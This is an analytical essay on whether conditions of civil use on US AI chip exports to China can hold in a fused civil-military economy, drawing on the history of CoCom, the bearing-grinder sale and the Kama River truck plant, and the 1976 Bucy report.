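# End-use licensing of AI chips in a fused civil and military economy, judged by the record of CoCom

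## What an end-use control must do, and what a fused economy does to it

Export controls are laws that let a government refuse or attach conditions to the sale of goods and technology abroad. The hard cases are dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license some advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to named buyers in China, on condition that no military user gets the chips or works on them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that officials have approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips requested. Some of the approvals went to Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War designates as Chinese military companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports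 that the chipmaker Nvidia has since stopped shipping its licensed chips and that Beijing has restricted their import. Whether or not the trade resumes, the licenses raise an old question about whether a condition of civil use can hold in a country where the state can turn civil firms to military purposes. The longest record to judge by is that of CoCom, the committee through which Western governments controlled strategic exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

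### How a license works

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. An official control list and the destination usually settle the first two questions, while restrictions based on the user and use depend on what the exporter knows. According to the Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide*, extra restrictions apply to certain items if the exporter has "knowledge" that they are going, even in part, to a military use or user. If the exporter knows that the use or user involves military intelligence, any item under BIS's jurisdiction needs a license.

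The BIS regulation *People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* also requires exporters to obtain a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce for most sizeable sales to China. The Chinese importer applies for the statement, which names the importer, exporter, end user and end use, and gives the quantity and value of the goods. A ministry official signs and seals it. A computer that needs a license needs this statement whatever its price, while for most other goods the threshold is $50,000. So the main written assurance of civil use comes from the government whose army Washington wants to keep from getting the item. The statement still has some value, because a ministry that seals false statements puts its country's later licenses at risk, and because BIS can hold the buyer to what it says. But it shows little more than what Beijing is willing to declare.

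BIS and other agencies then review the application. The general policy for China is to approve civil items for civil users. Military uses and users, and some sensitive goods, face a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse unless they see a special reason to approve. BIS may visit the buyer before it decides. It may also visit after delivery, in a post-shipment check, to confirm where the item is and how the buyer is using it. If a company blocks a visit, or BIS can't establish that the company is reliable, the Commerce Department says it may scrutinize future applications more closely or put the company on the Unverified List or the Entity List. The Entity List is more serious, because foreign organizations on it need a license to receive controlled American goods.

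All of those penalties bear on the company's next purchase. The goods it already has stay where they are.

### Three kinds of control

The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, distinguishes controls on listed goods, named users, particular uses and services, and notes that the United States can also aim several of these at a single country. A coarser division is enough for judging which controls can hold in China, because that depends mostly on how much the controlling government has to know.

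End-use licensing permits sales case by case, on conditions about who will use the item and for what. This is demanding because officials have to judge the buyer's intentions when they approve the sale, and then its conduct for as long as the item is useful.

A country-wide ban refuses the item to every buyer in a country, whatever use the buyer declares. The American chip controls of October 2022 took this form. Officials need to know only the item's destination, which is easier to establish than the buyer's intentions but still not easy, since goods can pass through third countries.

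The newest proposal is on-chip verification, which uses hardware or firmware to let an outsider confirm a chip's location or limit its use instead of relying on the buyer's word. It has no Cold War record, and its nearest precedent is the computers that Western firms sold to Soviet-bloc customers under supervision. A government would most likely use it as one more condition on a license rather than as a substitute for licensing. The condition would be only as useful as what it measures, and even an accurate location reading does not show whose work the chip is doing.

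### What makes an economy fused

A fused economy is one in which the state can turn civil firms, goods and know-how to military purposes. The US Commerce Department says China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately blurs the boundaries between the defense industry, universities and private business so that all of them can contribute to the People's Liberation Army.

Every economy is fused to some extent. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the Texas National Security Review on CoCom's lessons for China policy, argues that CoCom treated the Soviet economy and the Soviet military as separate domains, when in practice any country's commercial technology underpins its military power. American companies sell to the Pentagon too. Since fusion is a matter of degree, it helps to specify what varies from one economy to another.

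Kot (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, distinguishes how far the state can subordinate private firms to its own aims from how closely the civil and military industrial bases are interwoven. Both make it harder for foreigners to tell civil from military use, but they undermine a license in different ways. State power over firms makes a buyer's promise less reliable, because even a sincere buyer may be unable to refuse an order from its government. Interwoven industries make "civil use" harder to define. If one laboratory does the same work for a carmaker and a missile program, it is unclear what a promise of civil use would rule out. Kot warns that the evidence comes from a single case, and that the contrast between market economies and state capitalism can easily become a caricature. The distinction is still useful because a country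 could score high on one feature and low on the other.

### Diversion, shared use and displacement

A civil sale can help an army by three routes, which call for quite different defenses.

Diversion means moving an item to a user, place or use that the license did not allow. The declared buyer may be a front, the goods may be redirected in a third country, or an allied government may have licensed something it should have refused. Most people who worry about export controls have diversion in mind. Post-shipment checks are best suited to detecting it, because an inspector can count the machines at the licensed site and see whether any are missing.

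In shared use, the item stays where officials approved it but is also used for military work. Computers are especially vulnerable to this because users can send jobs and receive results over a network, possibly from another country, whereas a part made on a machine tool has to be carried out of the factory. In November 2026 BIS announced, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a rule to stop buyers from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), explains that a license requirement now covers advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Those chips are outside China and the customers need not be military,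 so this isn't strictly shared use of a licensed chip. But an inspector faces the same difficulty, because finding every chip in its rack doesn't show whose jobs have run on it.

Displacement is a military gain that arises because civil imports free domestic goods for military use. Suppose a Chinese bank buys imported chips and uses them to detect fraud, as it promised. The domestic chips that used to detect fraud now go to an army laboratory. The army has more chips than before, even though no imported chip has been used for military work.

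### How large displacement can be

Let C be the number of domestic chips now doing civil work, M the number of imported chips, and s the share of the work that can move from domestic chips to imported ones. Assume for now that one imported chip does the work of one domestic chip. The imports can't free more domestic chips than are in civil use, and they can't free more than their own number, so the changeover involves at most min(M, C) chips, the smaller of the two. Some of the work will not move, perhaps because the software runs only on domestic hardware. The military can therefore gain up to

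s × min(M, C)

chips. With C = 40, M = 100 and s = 0.8, the smaller number is 40 and the gain is 0.8 × 40 = 32. An inspector who visited every buyer would find all 100 imported chips in civil use.

Selling fewer chips can leave the military's gain unchanged. If imports are halved to 50, the military still gains 32, because M is still greater than C, which is 40. The gain falls only when M drops below C, so 20 imports yield 16. Even this may be too hopeful, because the formula assumes that the imports take over a typical mix of work, of which a fifth won't transfer. If planners pick the jobs that move most easily, the limit becomes min(M, s × C), which is still 32 in the original case but 20 instead of 16 when there are 20 imports. And if each imported chip does the work of two domestic ones, 20 imports can stand in for all 40, and the gain is 32 again.

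The January 2026 rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), limits exports of a given chip to half the computing power that American customers have received in the same product. This cap restricts M, but BIS tied it to American sales, while displacement depends on how M compares with C, a figure about China. A cap set this way could therefore cut displacement sharply or leave it unchanged.

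The real gain may fall short of the ceiling, because civil firms may put imported chips to new work and keep the old ones running, in which case no chips are freed. This is a serious possibility in China, where companies face growing demand for computing power, as AsiaOne noted. But domestic factories keep producing, and a firm that can import doesn't have to compete with the army for next year's domestic chips, so C should also include the domestic chips that civil buyers would otherwise have bought. It is hard to say how much this adds, and outsiders can't observe either C or s with any confidence.

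Displacement can also happen without a fused economy. In an ordinary market, when civil buyers turn to imports, domestic chips become cheaper and easier for the army to get. Fusion makes the effect faster and more certain because the state can order the reallocation.

### What each control can stop

| | Diversion | Shared use | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use licensing | Yes, if checks are frequent and honest | Only if someone can see what work the item does | No, unless a limit on quantity brings M below C |
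| Country-wide ban | Leaves no licensed items to divert inside the country; smuggling remains | Yes inside the country; abroad, only if the ban extends to remote access | Yes, to the extent that the ban keeps imports out |
| On-chip verification | Yes, if a location check can detect the move | Only if the hardware limits the work itself | No |

The case for a ban rests heavily on the last column. A ban acts on M directly, so officials don't need to know anything about C, s or the intentions of a bank. But it has to keep chips out, because a smuggled chip in a civil data center frees a domestic chip just as a licensed one does.

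### How to judge a control

The first measure is leakage, the share of controlled items that reaches a user or use the rules forbid. It is misleading on its own, since in the worked example leakage is zero but the army is still 32 chips better off.

Displacement is visible only when a control is judged by a second measure, delay, which is how much later the rival gets a military capability than it would have without the control. Delay is closer to what governments want, but measuring it requires guessing when the rival would otherwise have got the capability. The Soviet Union lagged behind the West in technology during the CoCom years, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the inefficiency of the Soviet economy was perhaps the most important reason. The article counts CoCom a clear failure if it was supposed to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but the answer is much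 less certain if the aim was to preserve a Western lead.

An end-use control must also detect a breach before the army has finished its work, because discovering it later allows punishment but is too late for prevention. If a weapons project needs a computer for three months, a yearly visit will probably miss it.

The last test of a control is how much trade it loses and how much it strains relations with allies, and broad controls do worst on it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that CoCom's list grew over time, and that this growth weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, even though conditions were unusually favorable to cooperation. CSIS found that most allies today have no legal equivalent of the Entity List and no power to apply restrictions to a whole country. For a country-wide chip ban, Washington must therefore either persuade them to change their laws or extend its own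 rules to their companies.

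## 1949 to 1968: denial by country

By 1948 the United States was trying to align its allies' export controls with its own, because it could not deny the Soviet bloc much by acting alone. The Department of Commerce's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret staff study, traces the American controls to a National Security Council decision of December 1947. The controls soon cut American trade sharply. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1951*, commercial exports to the Soviet Union and its European satellites fell from $207.5 million in 1947 to $26.1 million in the first ten months of 1950. The bloc, including China, still imported about $1.7 billion worth of Western goods in 1950.

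### A committee without a treaty

The United States first approached European governments one at a time. By mid-1949 officials saw that they needed a common forum, and that autumn an informal Consultative Group of ministers and senior officials formed in Paris. Its working body, the Coordinating Committee or CoCom, began meeting early in 1950. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, lists the original members as the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Sweden and Switzerland, which could supply some of the same technology, stayed out but cooperated informally.

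CoCom had no treaty, and its members may never have put their agreement in writing. They had no legal duty to follow its decisions, and only national courts could punish a firm that broke the rules. The members kept its work highly confidential, partly because publicity might have forced some European governments to withdraw.

American aid helps to explain why Western European governments joined CoCom. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reprints figures that Gunnar Adler-Karlsson collected for *Western Economic Warfare 1947–1967*, a history of the embargo. American aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion in 1949, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. That trade did not exceed the aid until 1955. Congress made the link between aid and the embargo explicit in the Battle Act of 1951, which threatened to end economic aid to any country that would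 not cooperate (Wallerstein and Snyder, 1991, *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*). The United States never carried out the threat. According to the Commerce study, aid helped, but a shared fear of the Soviet bloc mattered more. The effects of aid and fear are hard to separate because both declined after the Korean War.

### How CoCom controlled a sale

CoCom kept one list for munitions, one for atomic energy and one for industrial goods. Dual-use items were on the industrial list, which had three grades:

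- List I items were under embargo, and a member could sell one only if CoCom granted an exception.
- List II items could go to the bloc in fixed quantities.
- List III items could be sold freely, but the exporting government had to watch their end use and report the sale to CoCom.

So CoCom did use end-use controls in its early years, but it reserved them for the goods that worried it least.

Every decision had to be unanimous, which made it hard for Washington to add items to the list. The Department of Commerce describes American diplomats trying to isolate a single objector so that the others could press it to give way. The unanimity rule also let each member veto the others' exceptions, and Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, notes that the United States used this veto most. A member that lost the argument could still go ahead by declaring a national interest. A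 State Department official estimated that members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years, though governments often kept awkward cases away from the committee.

A firm seeking an exception asked its own government to submit a request to CoCom. Delegates considered requests at weekly meetings in Paris, and each approval covered only one sale. American reviewers looked at the item's specifications, its proposed end use and end user, and whether the buyer could get it elsewhere. In the early years, exceptions also helped Washington avoid applying the Battle Act. The president could continue aid to a country that had shipped embargoed goods if ending the aid would harm American security, and a CoCom exception gave him grounds for saying so. The value of approved exceptions remained small through the 1960s, at $11 million in 1967 and $8 million in 1968, before growing rapidly in the 1970s.

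Members also had to stop goods from reaching the bloc through a friendly country. Under the import certificate and delivery verification system, the importing government certified that the goods would enter its territory and come under its export controls, then confirmed that they had arrived. Under a separate transit certificate system, listed goods could cross a member country on their way to the bloc only if the original exporting country had authorized the shipment.

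These papers were more credible than the end-user statement that China's Ministry of Commerce now signs for Chinese importers, because they came from governments that ran their own export controls. But they showed only that an item had reached a friendly country. Whether it stayed there depended on how well that country policed its exports.

The United States was not willing to leave control of re-exports to its allies. Under American law, a French firm that wanted to resell an American item abroad needed a new license from Washington, just as an American firm would. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, no other CoCom member controlled re-exports in this way. Britain and West Germany had no comparable control over their machines once those machines had legally entered another country.

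### From the Korean War list to the cuts of 1954 and 1958

CoCom did not publish its lists, but Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated their length from national lists and private interviews. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reproduces their count of items under embargo:

| Date | Items | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | |
| January 1952 | 285 | +199 |
| March 1954 | 265 | −20 |
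| August 1954 | 170 | −95 |
| March 1958 | 181 | +11 |
| July 1958 | 118 | −63 |
| August 1965 | 161 | +43 |
| September 1969 | 156 | −5 |
| March 1976 | 149 | −7 |

The list more than tripled in just over two years, as the Korean War made governments more willing to restrict trade. Some early entries, such as the typewriters Galeev and Sastry mention, had little obvious strategic value.

The arguments over individual items reflected a disagreement about what counted as military. The other members accepted controls on goods of direct military importance. The United States also wanted to restrict goods that supported the bloc's industry, because that industry supplied the bloc's forces, but most of its allies disagreed. This was an early version of today's argument about fused economies, and the allies largely won it within CoCom. American law moved the other way in 1962, when Congress extended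 the grounds for refusing an export to include a country's "economic potential" as well as its military potential.

In August 1954, CoCom cut its other lists as well as the embargo list. The Department of Commerce reports that the list of items under quantity limits fell from about 90 to 20, and the surveillance list from about 100 to 60. Members by then expected a long period of tension short of war, and their recovering industries wanted customers. They also thought they could enforce a shorter list with simpler definitions more effectively. Another review in 1958 removed about a third of the items still under embargo.

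### The stricter embargo on China

After China entered the Korean War, CoCom's members agreed to treat it more harshly than the Soviet Union. In November 1952 they set up a separate China Committee, ChinCom, which administered an additional list of embargoed goods. Officials called the gap between the two sets of controls the "China differential".

The 1954 cuts widened this gap because they applied only to the Soviet Union and its European allies. Western firms could sell more goods to Eastern Europe, and some of those goods went on to China. Japan complained that its geography excluded it from the trade the Europeans were gaining. The Commerce study found that Japan was itself taking full advantage of exceptions and loopholes in the China controls.

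By 1956 exceptions had made the China differential much less strict. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) valued that year's exceptions at $79 million, equal to nearly two-fifths of China's recorded imports from ChinCom countries. The procedure that members used most required them only to notify the committee afterwards. In January 1957 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that the exceptions procedure "gives us some latitude" (Hansard, 1957).

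In May, France proposed ending the differential within a year. The United States offered to free many items in return for tighter controls on the rest, and later backed a compromise that most members supported. Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May, according to Hansard, Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc, and said he expected most of the others to follow. ChinCom could change its policy only by unanimous agreement, but that rule could not force Britain to keep applying the policy, and the differential ended that year.

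The CIA estimated that ending the differential would save China about $35 million a year in transport costs and premium prices, less than a tenth of its recorded imports from non-Communist countries. Ending it would not greatly increase the range of goods China could get, because China was already getting most of them through other countries. The American embargo, which continued, denied China few goods for the same reason. Its main effect was to cost China about $75 million a year in export earnings and in money sent home by Chinese living in the United States.

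### What the embargo achieved

In *Consequences of a Relaxation of Non-Communist Controls on Trade* (1954), American intelligence agencies compared what the Soviet bloc was spending to make or smuggle controlled goods with what it would pay for them on the open market. They estimated that relaxing the controls would bring in an extra $500 million to $1 billion of imports a year and leave the bloc $300 million to $600 million better off. This implies that goods worth a dollar in the West were costing the bloc about $1.60. But the total gain was only a quarter to a half of 1 percent of the European bloc's national product, and the agencies thought the increase in its military potential would almost certainly be small.

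The estimate assumed that the West would go on refusing arms, atomic materials, certain ships and metals, and a small group of advanced electronics and machine tools. It therefore shows that the rest of the embargo, though broad, was worth little by 1954, but it does not measure the value of refusing these core goods.

It also describes how the bloc's planners coped by moving scarce materials out of less strategic industries, developing substitutes and building new factories. The strain was greatest just after the controls began and then eased. Moving materials in this way is displacement in reverse, because when imports stop, a fused economy can protect the army by taking goods from civil industry. A broad embargo on such an economy is therefore likely to hurt civilians first.

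The Department of Commerce concluded in 1955 that the controls had hindered the growth of the bloc's military and industrial power without preventing it. This was a modest claim from a department that helped run the controls and had some reason to think well of them. Trade between the European bloc and the non-Communist world had fallen by about 25 percent since 1948, but the intelligence agencies attributed part of the drop to the bloc's own pursuit of self-sufficiency rather than to the controls. Marks argues that this self-imposed isolation made the controls much easier to enforce.

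### Soviet computers and the IBM 360

The Soviet Union relied on its own computer designs until the late 1960s. It had capable engineers but built too many kinds of machine, many of which could not run one another's programs or share equipment. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) lists thirteen models that a single ministry was due to build in 1970, among them the BESM-6 and several in the Ural and Minsk series. Output was also low, and Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, warned the leadership that the United States was producing 22 times as many computers.

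IBM had meanwhile addressed the compatibility problem with System/360, a family of machines of different sizes, announced in 1964, that could all run the same software. Soviet planners wanted a family of their own, which they called Ryad ("row"), and V. K. Levin led the pilot project. Levin recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that an expert commission decided in January 1967 to reproduce a foreign design exactly, so that Soviet users could run the foreign software. He writes that nobody in the country was seriously trying to write comparable system software.

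A Soviet government decree of 30 December 1967 ordered a large expansion of domestic computer production, along with some purchases of foreign licenses and equipment, according to Bodrova and colleagues, who studied the text after it became available in 2025. Many accounts instead treat the decree as the moment when the Soviet Union gave up on its own computers. The plan called for Soviet industry to build 24,300 computers between 1968 and 1975, in 40 new factories and 56 rebuilt ones. By June 1969 a party official was reporting that funding had fallen to little more than a third of what had been promised in earlier decisions. The Ryad project was also short of equipment and mathematicians.

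The leadership had not settled on IBM either. Until the end of 1969 it considered licenses from ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany, which would have cost less, but it did not provide the foreign currency in time. IBM's design also had better documentation, and Soviet bookshops sold translations of some of its manuals. The date of the decision is less certain than Levin's account suggests. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Academy official had revealed a plan to copy the 360 about five years before the official date of December 1969.

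The embargo probably did not force this choice. It kept IBM out of the Soviet market, but Levin, who was defending a decision he had helped to make, attributes the choice mainly to software and documentation. Bodrova and Kalinov, in *How IBM Won*, are more critical, and blame leaders who did not grasp how important computers were, as well as rivalry between departments. In both accounts, the main causes were domestic. The embargo also did little to protect the design, because IBM had to publish its manuals for customers worldwide. Building the machines was harder, and the Soviet Union still lacked equipment and skilled people for this.

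### Whether a short list worked better

*Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, once its members had settled on a narrow embargo. The low value of exceptions in 1967 and 1968 fits this judgment, as does the members' belief in 1954 that a shorter list would be easier to enforce. The West also gave up little by shortening the list if the 1954 intelligence estimate was right, since the bloc could already make or smuggle most of the items removed.

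The number of items on the list gives weaker support. The list was about as long in 1976 as in 1965, yet exceptions rose from $8 million in 1968 to $214 million in 1977, so its length cannot explain the rise. A more likely cause is that the members, including the United States, had become much keener to trade with the bloc. The number of items is also a crude measure of how much CoCom restricted, because one entry for computers could matter more than dozens for metals.

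Shortening the list did not produce lasting agreement either. In 1954 the intelligence agencies predicted that members would cooperate better on a shorter list but keep asking for more cuts. Within four years the members had abandoned the China differential and shortened the list again.

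## 1969 to 1979: machine tools and trucks sold for civil use

The Export Administration Act of 1969 required American officials to promote trade as well as keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, which had been their task under earlier law. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, Congress recommended for the first time that officials consider foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get the same item from another country. President Nixon wanted to use trade to reward Soviet cooperation as part of détente, the policy of reducing tensions.

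In May 1971 Nixon approved the sale of 311 gear-cutting machines to three Soviet vehicle plants, after turning the same American company down three times. *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, draws on the files to trace the argument. The defense secretary at first believed that the machines would substantially strengthen the Soviet military, and wanted a specific concession in return. The State Department suggested approving the sale and then asking Moscow to help improve conditions for American prisoners in North Vietnam. The Defense Department eventually dropped its objection, citing the state of relations with Moscow and a new belief that the same machines would have little or no military effect.

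CoCom became more permissive too. It approved 4,423 exceptions between 1971 and 1975. Since 2,889 of them came in the last two years, it must have approved only about 500 a year before that. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives the outcomes from 1974:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
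| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

*Hard Then, Harder Now* puts exceptions in the thousands a year, which is too high, but CoCom did refuse very few requests. The United States was known as the strictest member, yet it made about half of the successful requests. One likely reason is that it led the world in computers, which made up 63 percent of the value of exceptions in 1977. CoCom refused none of the American requests in these four years, while the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. The count of refusals makes the system look laxer than it was because it leaves out withdrawn requests. In 1976 members withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million that CoCom approved, so some of the largest proposed sales did not go through.

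Officials approving a sale for civil use also need to know what else the item can do. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed five systems for finding oil, with a new kind of processor that could also help detect submarines. The press had widely reported the processors' military uses two years earlier, but GAO found that nobody reviewing the license had considered those uses. In GAO's other seven cases, officials knew about the military risk and approved the sale anyway.

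One of those approvals helped start an integrated-circuit industry in Poland. In March 1972 Nixon withdrew American objections to other CoCom members selling Poland the means to mass-produce the circuits for television sets, calculators and small computers. The same circuits could go into military equipment. When an American team later toured Polish plants, its hosts would not let it see much of the equipment the foreign supplier had provided. A senior Polish official explained that Poland had acquired some of its equipment illegally and might lose its suppliers if the Americans confirmed this.

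### The bearing grinders of 1972

Missile guidance systems rely on gyroscopes, which need very precise bearings. In 1961 the Commerce Department revoked licenses to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, because the bearings had both military and civil uses. In 1972 it licensed similar machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now* identifies the seller as Bryant Grinder, though GAO does not name it.

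Four months before the approval, the interagency committee that reviewed such cases had unanimously recommended refusal. It already had evidence that several foreign manufacturers offered comparable machines and that a recent attempt to get CoCom to control them had failed. The White House received this advice just before Nixon visited Moscow and did not adopt it. After he returned, the administration reopened the case, citing foreign availability. Nixon's stated policy ruled out that argument for any export that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware.

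The Commerce Department then sent a technician to a Swiss bearing manufacturer that had reportedly sold grinders to the Soviet Union. He watched American and Swiss machines working side by side and judged them comparable. The Defense Department withdrew its objection without considering whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling. The committee met again and reversed its advice with little discussion.

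GAO records that the machines were going to various places in the Soviet Union. It mentions no civil use declared by the buyers and no condition on who could have the bearings, so on this record the Soviet Union could have used all of them in missiles without breaking a promise. All the reviewing officials knew that the machines could, and probably would, significantly ease the Soviet military's shortage of precision bearings.

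It is much harder to establish whether the machines made Soviet missiles more accurate. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says they probably improved guidance. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, an article on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, calls them critically important for making bearings essential to missile guidance. It reports that the Soviet Union eventually imported 164 of the machines.

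Soviet missiles became more accurate in the years after the sale. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used papers from the Soviet archives to reconstruct their performance. Accuracy is usually measured as the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. This radius was 650 to 700 meters for the first Soviet missiles with several independently aimed warheads, which entered service in the mid-1970s. Engineers began developing improved versions in 1976, concentrating on the guidance system and the stage that releases the warheads. These versions entered service in 1979 with a radius of about 350 to 430 meters.

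So the timing is consistent with a contribution from the grinders, but the improved missiles were less accurate than Washington believed. American intelligence credited them with a radius of 220 to 280 meters. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles that accurate until 1988, so the grinders could not have given the earlier missiles the accuracy that American analysts reported.

The Soviet Union also had its own source of precision bearings. The Russian manufacturer OK-Loza traces its origins to a decree that Stalin signed in 1949, after designers of rocket control systems found that they needed very small precision bearings to get the accuracy they wanted. This supports the claim that bearings mattered to guidance, but it also means the Soviet Union had been working on the problem for more than twenty years before the American sale. An essay from the Hoover Institution instead attributes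 the limits of Soviet accuracy to the computer chips in the missiles.

The most plausible military benefit is that the grinders let Soviet factories make more good bearings. That would fit the shortage that American officials knew about, and it could be true even if the bearings were no better than the best existing Soviet ones. But the American license may have made little difference even here if the Swiss would have supplied the same machines.

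### The Kama River truck plant

The Kama River plant, about 550 miles east of Moscow, was the largest heavy truck factory in the world. Western European and American companies supplied much of its equipment in the 1970s. *Exporting U.S. Technology* puts its planned output at 150,000 to 200,000 ten-ton trucks a year, more than the largest American manufacturer of heavy trucks could make. American officials knew that trucks had military value before the United States granted the first big licenses. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had already complained that the Soviet Union was shipping trucks to North Vietnam for use on the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

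In 1972 the United States licensed five milling machines for the plant, three of them numerically controlled, or guided by coded instructions. They were the first items on CoCom's embargo list that it licensed for the project. The machines could make parts for both civil and military products. GAO found that officials relied partly on the applicant's account of foreign competition and did not visit foreign manufacturers or speak to them independently. The reviewing committee was unsure whether Nixon's decision to take part in the project covered embargoed machines. It recommended approval but raised the question with the White House.

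A large American computer to run the plant's foundry followed in 1975, on much stricter terms. Officials worried that Soviet scientists would use spare computing time for weapons research. A task force led by the Defense Department drew up ten safeguards, including keeping the seller's staff at the plant for four or five years and monitoring the computer's use. The seller refused to let its employees collect usage figures for the US government, because Soviet authorities might accuse them of spying. Under the compromise, a representative of the plant would send monthly reports to the American embassy and the seller would countersign them. GAO could not confirm that the final license included all of these terms, because the Commerce Department could not find it.

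Soviet forces entered Afghanistan in December 1979. On December 31, a confidential Commerce Department memorandum reported that they had trucks from the Kama plant with them, information that came from the CIA, according to Farnsworth (1980) in *Soviet Is Using Trucks U.S. Technology Built in Afghan Operations*, a New York Times report. *Lawsuit to Discover Technology Shipments*, another article on Schlafly's website, says that a CIA official, Hans Heymann, had told a closed congressional hearing that the plant was making military trucks and other military vehicles. The article accuses the Commerce Department of trusting the Soviet Union to build only civilian trucks, but the department had secured no such promise. Farnsworth reports that the agreement for American assistance did not restrict how the Soviet Union used the vehicles.

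The army's use of the trucks therefore broke no condition. The strictest conditions covered the computer, which could have met all of them while helping to make army trucks. Officials had reasoned that the Soviet Union would not risk diverting much of the computer's capacity because the foundry was too important. They may well have been right, but if the computer worked only on truck parts, its usage reports would have shown full compliance even when the trucks went to the army.

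Even if Kama's trucks had gone only to civil customers, they could have freed other factories' trucks for the army. The Defense Department had a similar concern about a later proposal to equip a Soviet factory for combine harvesters. According to a declassified CIA document, it worried that the new factory could free other combine plants for military manufacturing.

The sighting in Afghanistan proves that the army used Kama trucks, but it doesn't show how much the army gained from them. A government that could assign these trucks to an invasion could also, without the Kama plant, have taken others from farms and building sites. If it would have done that, the plant's main effect was to spare civilians a truck shortage. The army would have gained more in a long war that used up trucks faster than the older factories could replace them.

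### The Bucy report

Four years before those trucks became a scandal, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, argued in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) that officials were paying attention to the wrong things. The study is usually known as the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. He led its task force from industry and government, which had subcommittees on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors.

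Its central claim is that a country becomes stronger by learning how to design and manufacture things, much more than by buying them. Products wear out and become obsolete, but know-how gives the buyer a base for further advances, and the seller can't take it back. The task force also thought that engineers could rarely work out current manufacturing methods by taking a product apart. It therefore wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export:

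- detailed design and manufacturing instructions, especially with teaching
- "keystone" equipment, the one specialized machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line
- products that come with extensive information on operating, applying or maintaining them

The task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by effectiveness. Turnkey factories, which a foreign company builds and hands over ready to run, came at the top, along with licenses that included extensive teaching. Ordinary product sales came near the bottom, and the task force proposed freeing most of them from controls. It thought the licensing system had its priorities backwards. Officials received more than 200 applications a day and gave routine product sales as much attention as transfers of know-how.

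A second test was how far the technology would take the buyer beyond its existing abilities. Officials should refuse a revolutionary advance but could approve a small step along a path the buyer was already following. The aim was to preserve lead time, the number of years by which the United States was ahead.

The two tests can lead to opposite conclusions. Kama was close to a turnkey factory, so it warranted strict control under the first test. But much of the project might have passed the second, because the Soviet Union already made trucks. The grinders look like keystone equipment, which the report warns can allow a country with an established industry to expand production quickly. Yet the Soviet bearing industry had served missile designers since 1949, so it might have counted as already on the same path. The report leaves such judgments to experts in each technology.

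### What it said about promises of civil use

The report calls end-use statements and safeguards "deterrents" because they may discourage military use but cannot rule it out. Bucy's covering memorandum says officials should neither rely on nor use them. The formal recommendations are milder. They reject deterrents for know-how and say officials should not rely on them to keep manufacturing equipment out of military work. For product sales, they say deterrents "may have some face value" if the government can punish violations. Officials should not use them where the United States needs a high degree of certainty.

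The task force objected to end-use statements because a promise does not change what a machine can do. If a machine can make military parts, officials should decide before the sale whether they can accept that. End-use statements help only when the buyer will consume the product directly in a way nobody can alter.

Safeguards had a different weakness because they depended on the seller to monitor its own customer. For small and medium computers, the only check was an occasional visit by the seller's representative. Large computers came with resident staff and monthly accounts of use, but the company still had to report any misuse by its customer, and its employees had no diplomatic protection if the host government acted against them. The penalties were also mild. Washington might stop further sales for the same use or temporarily deny the exporter licenses. The Soviet bloc accepted these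 safeguards, but China was reluctant to accept any.

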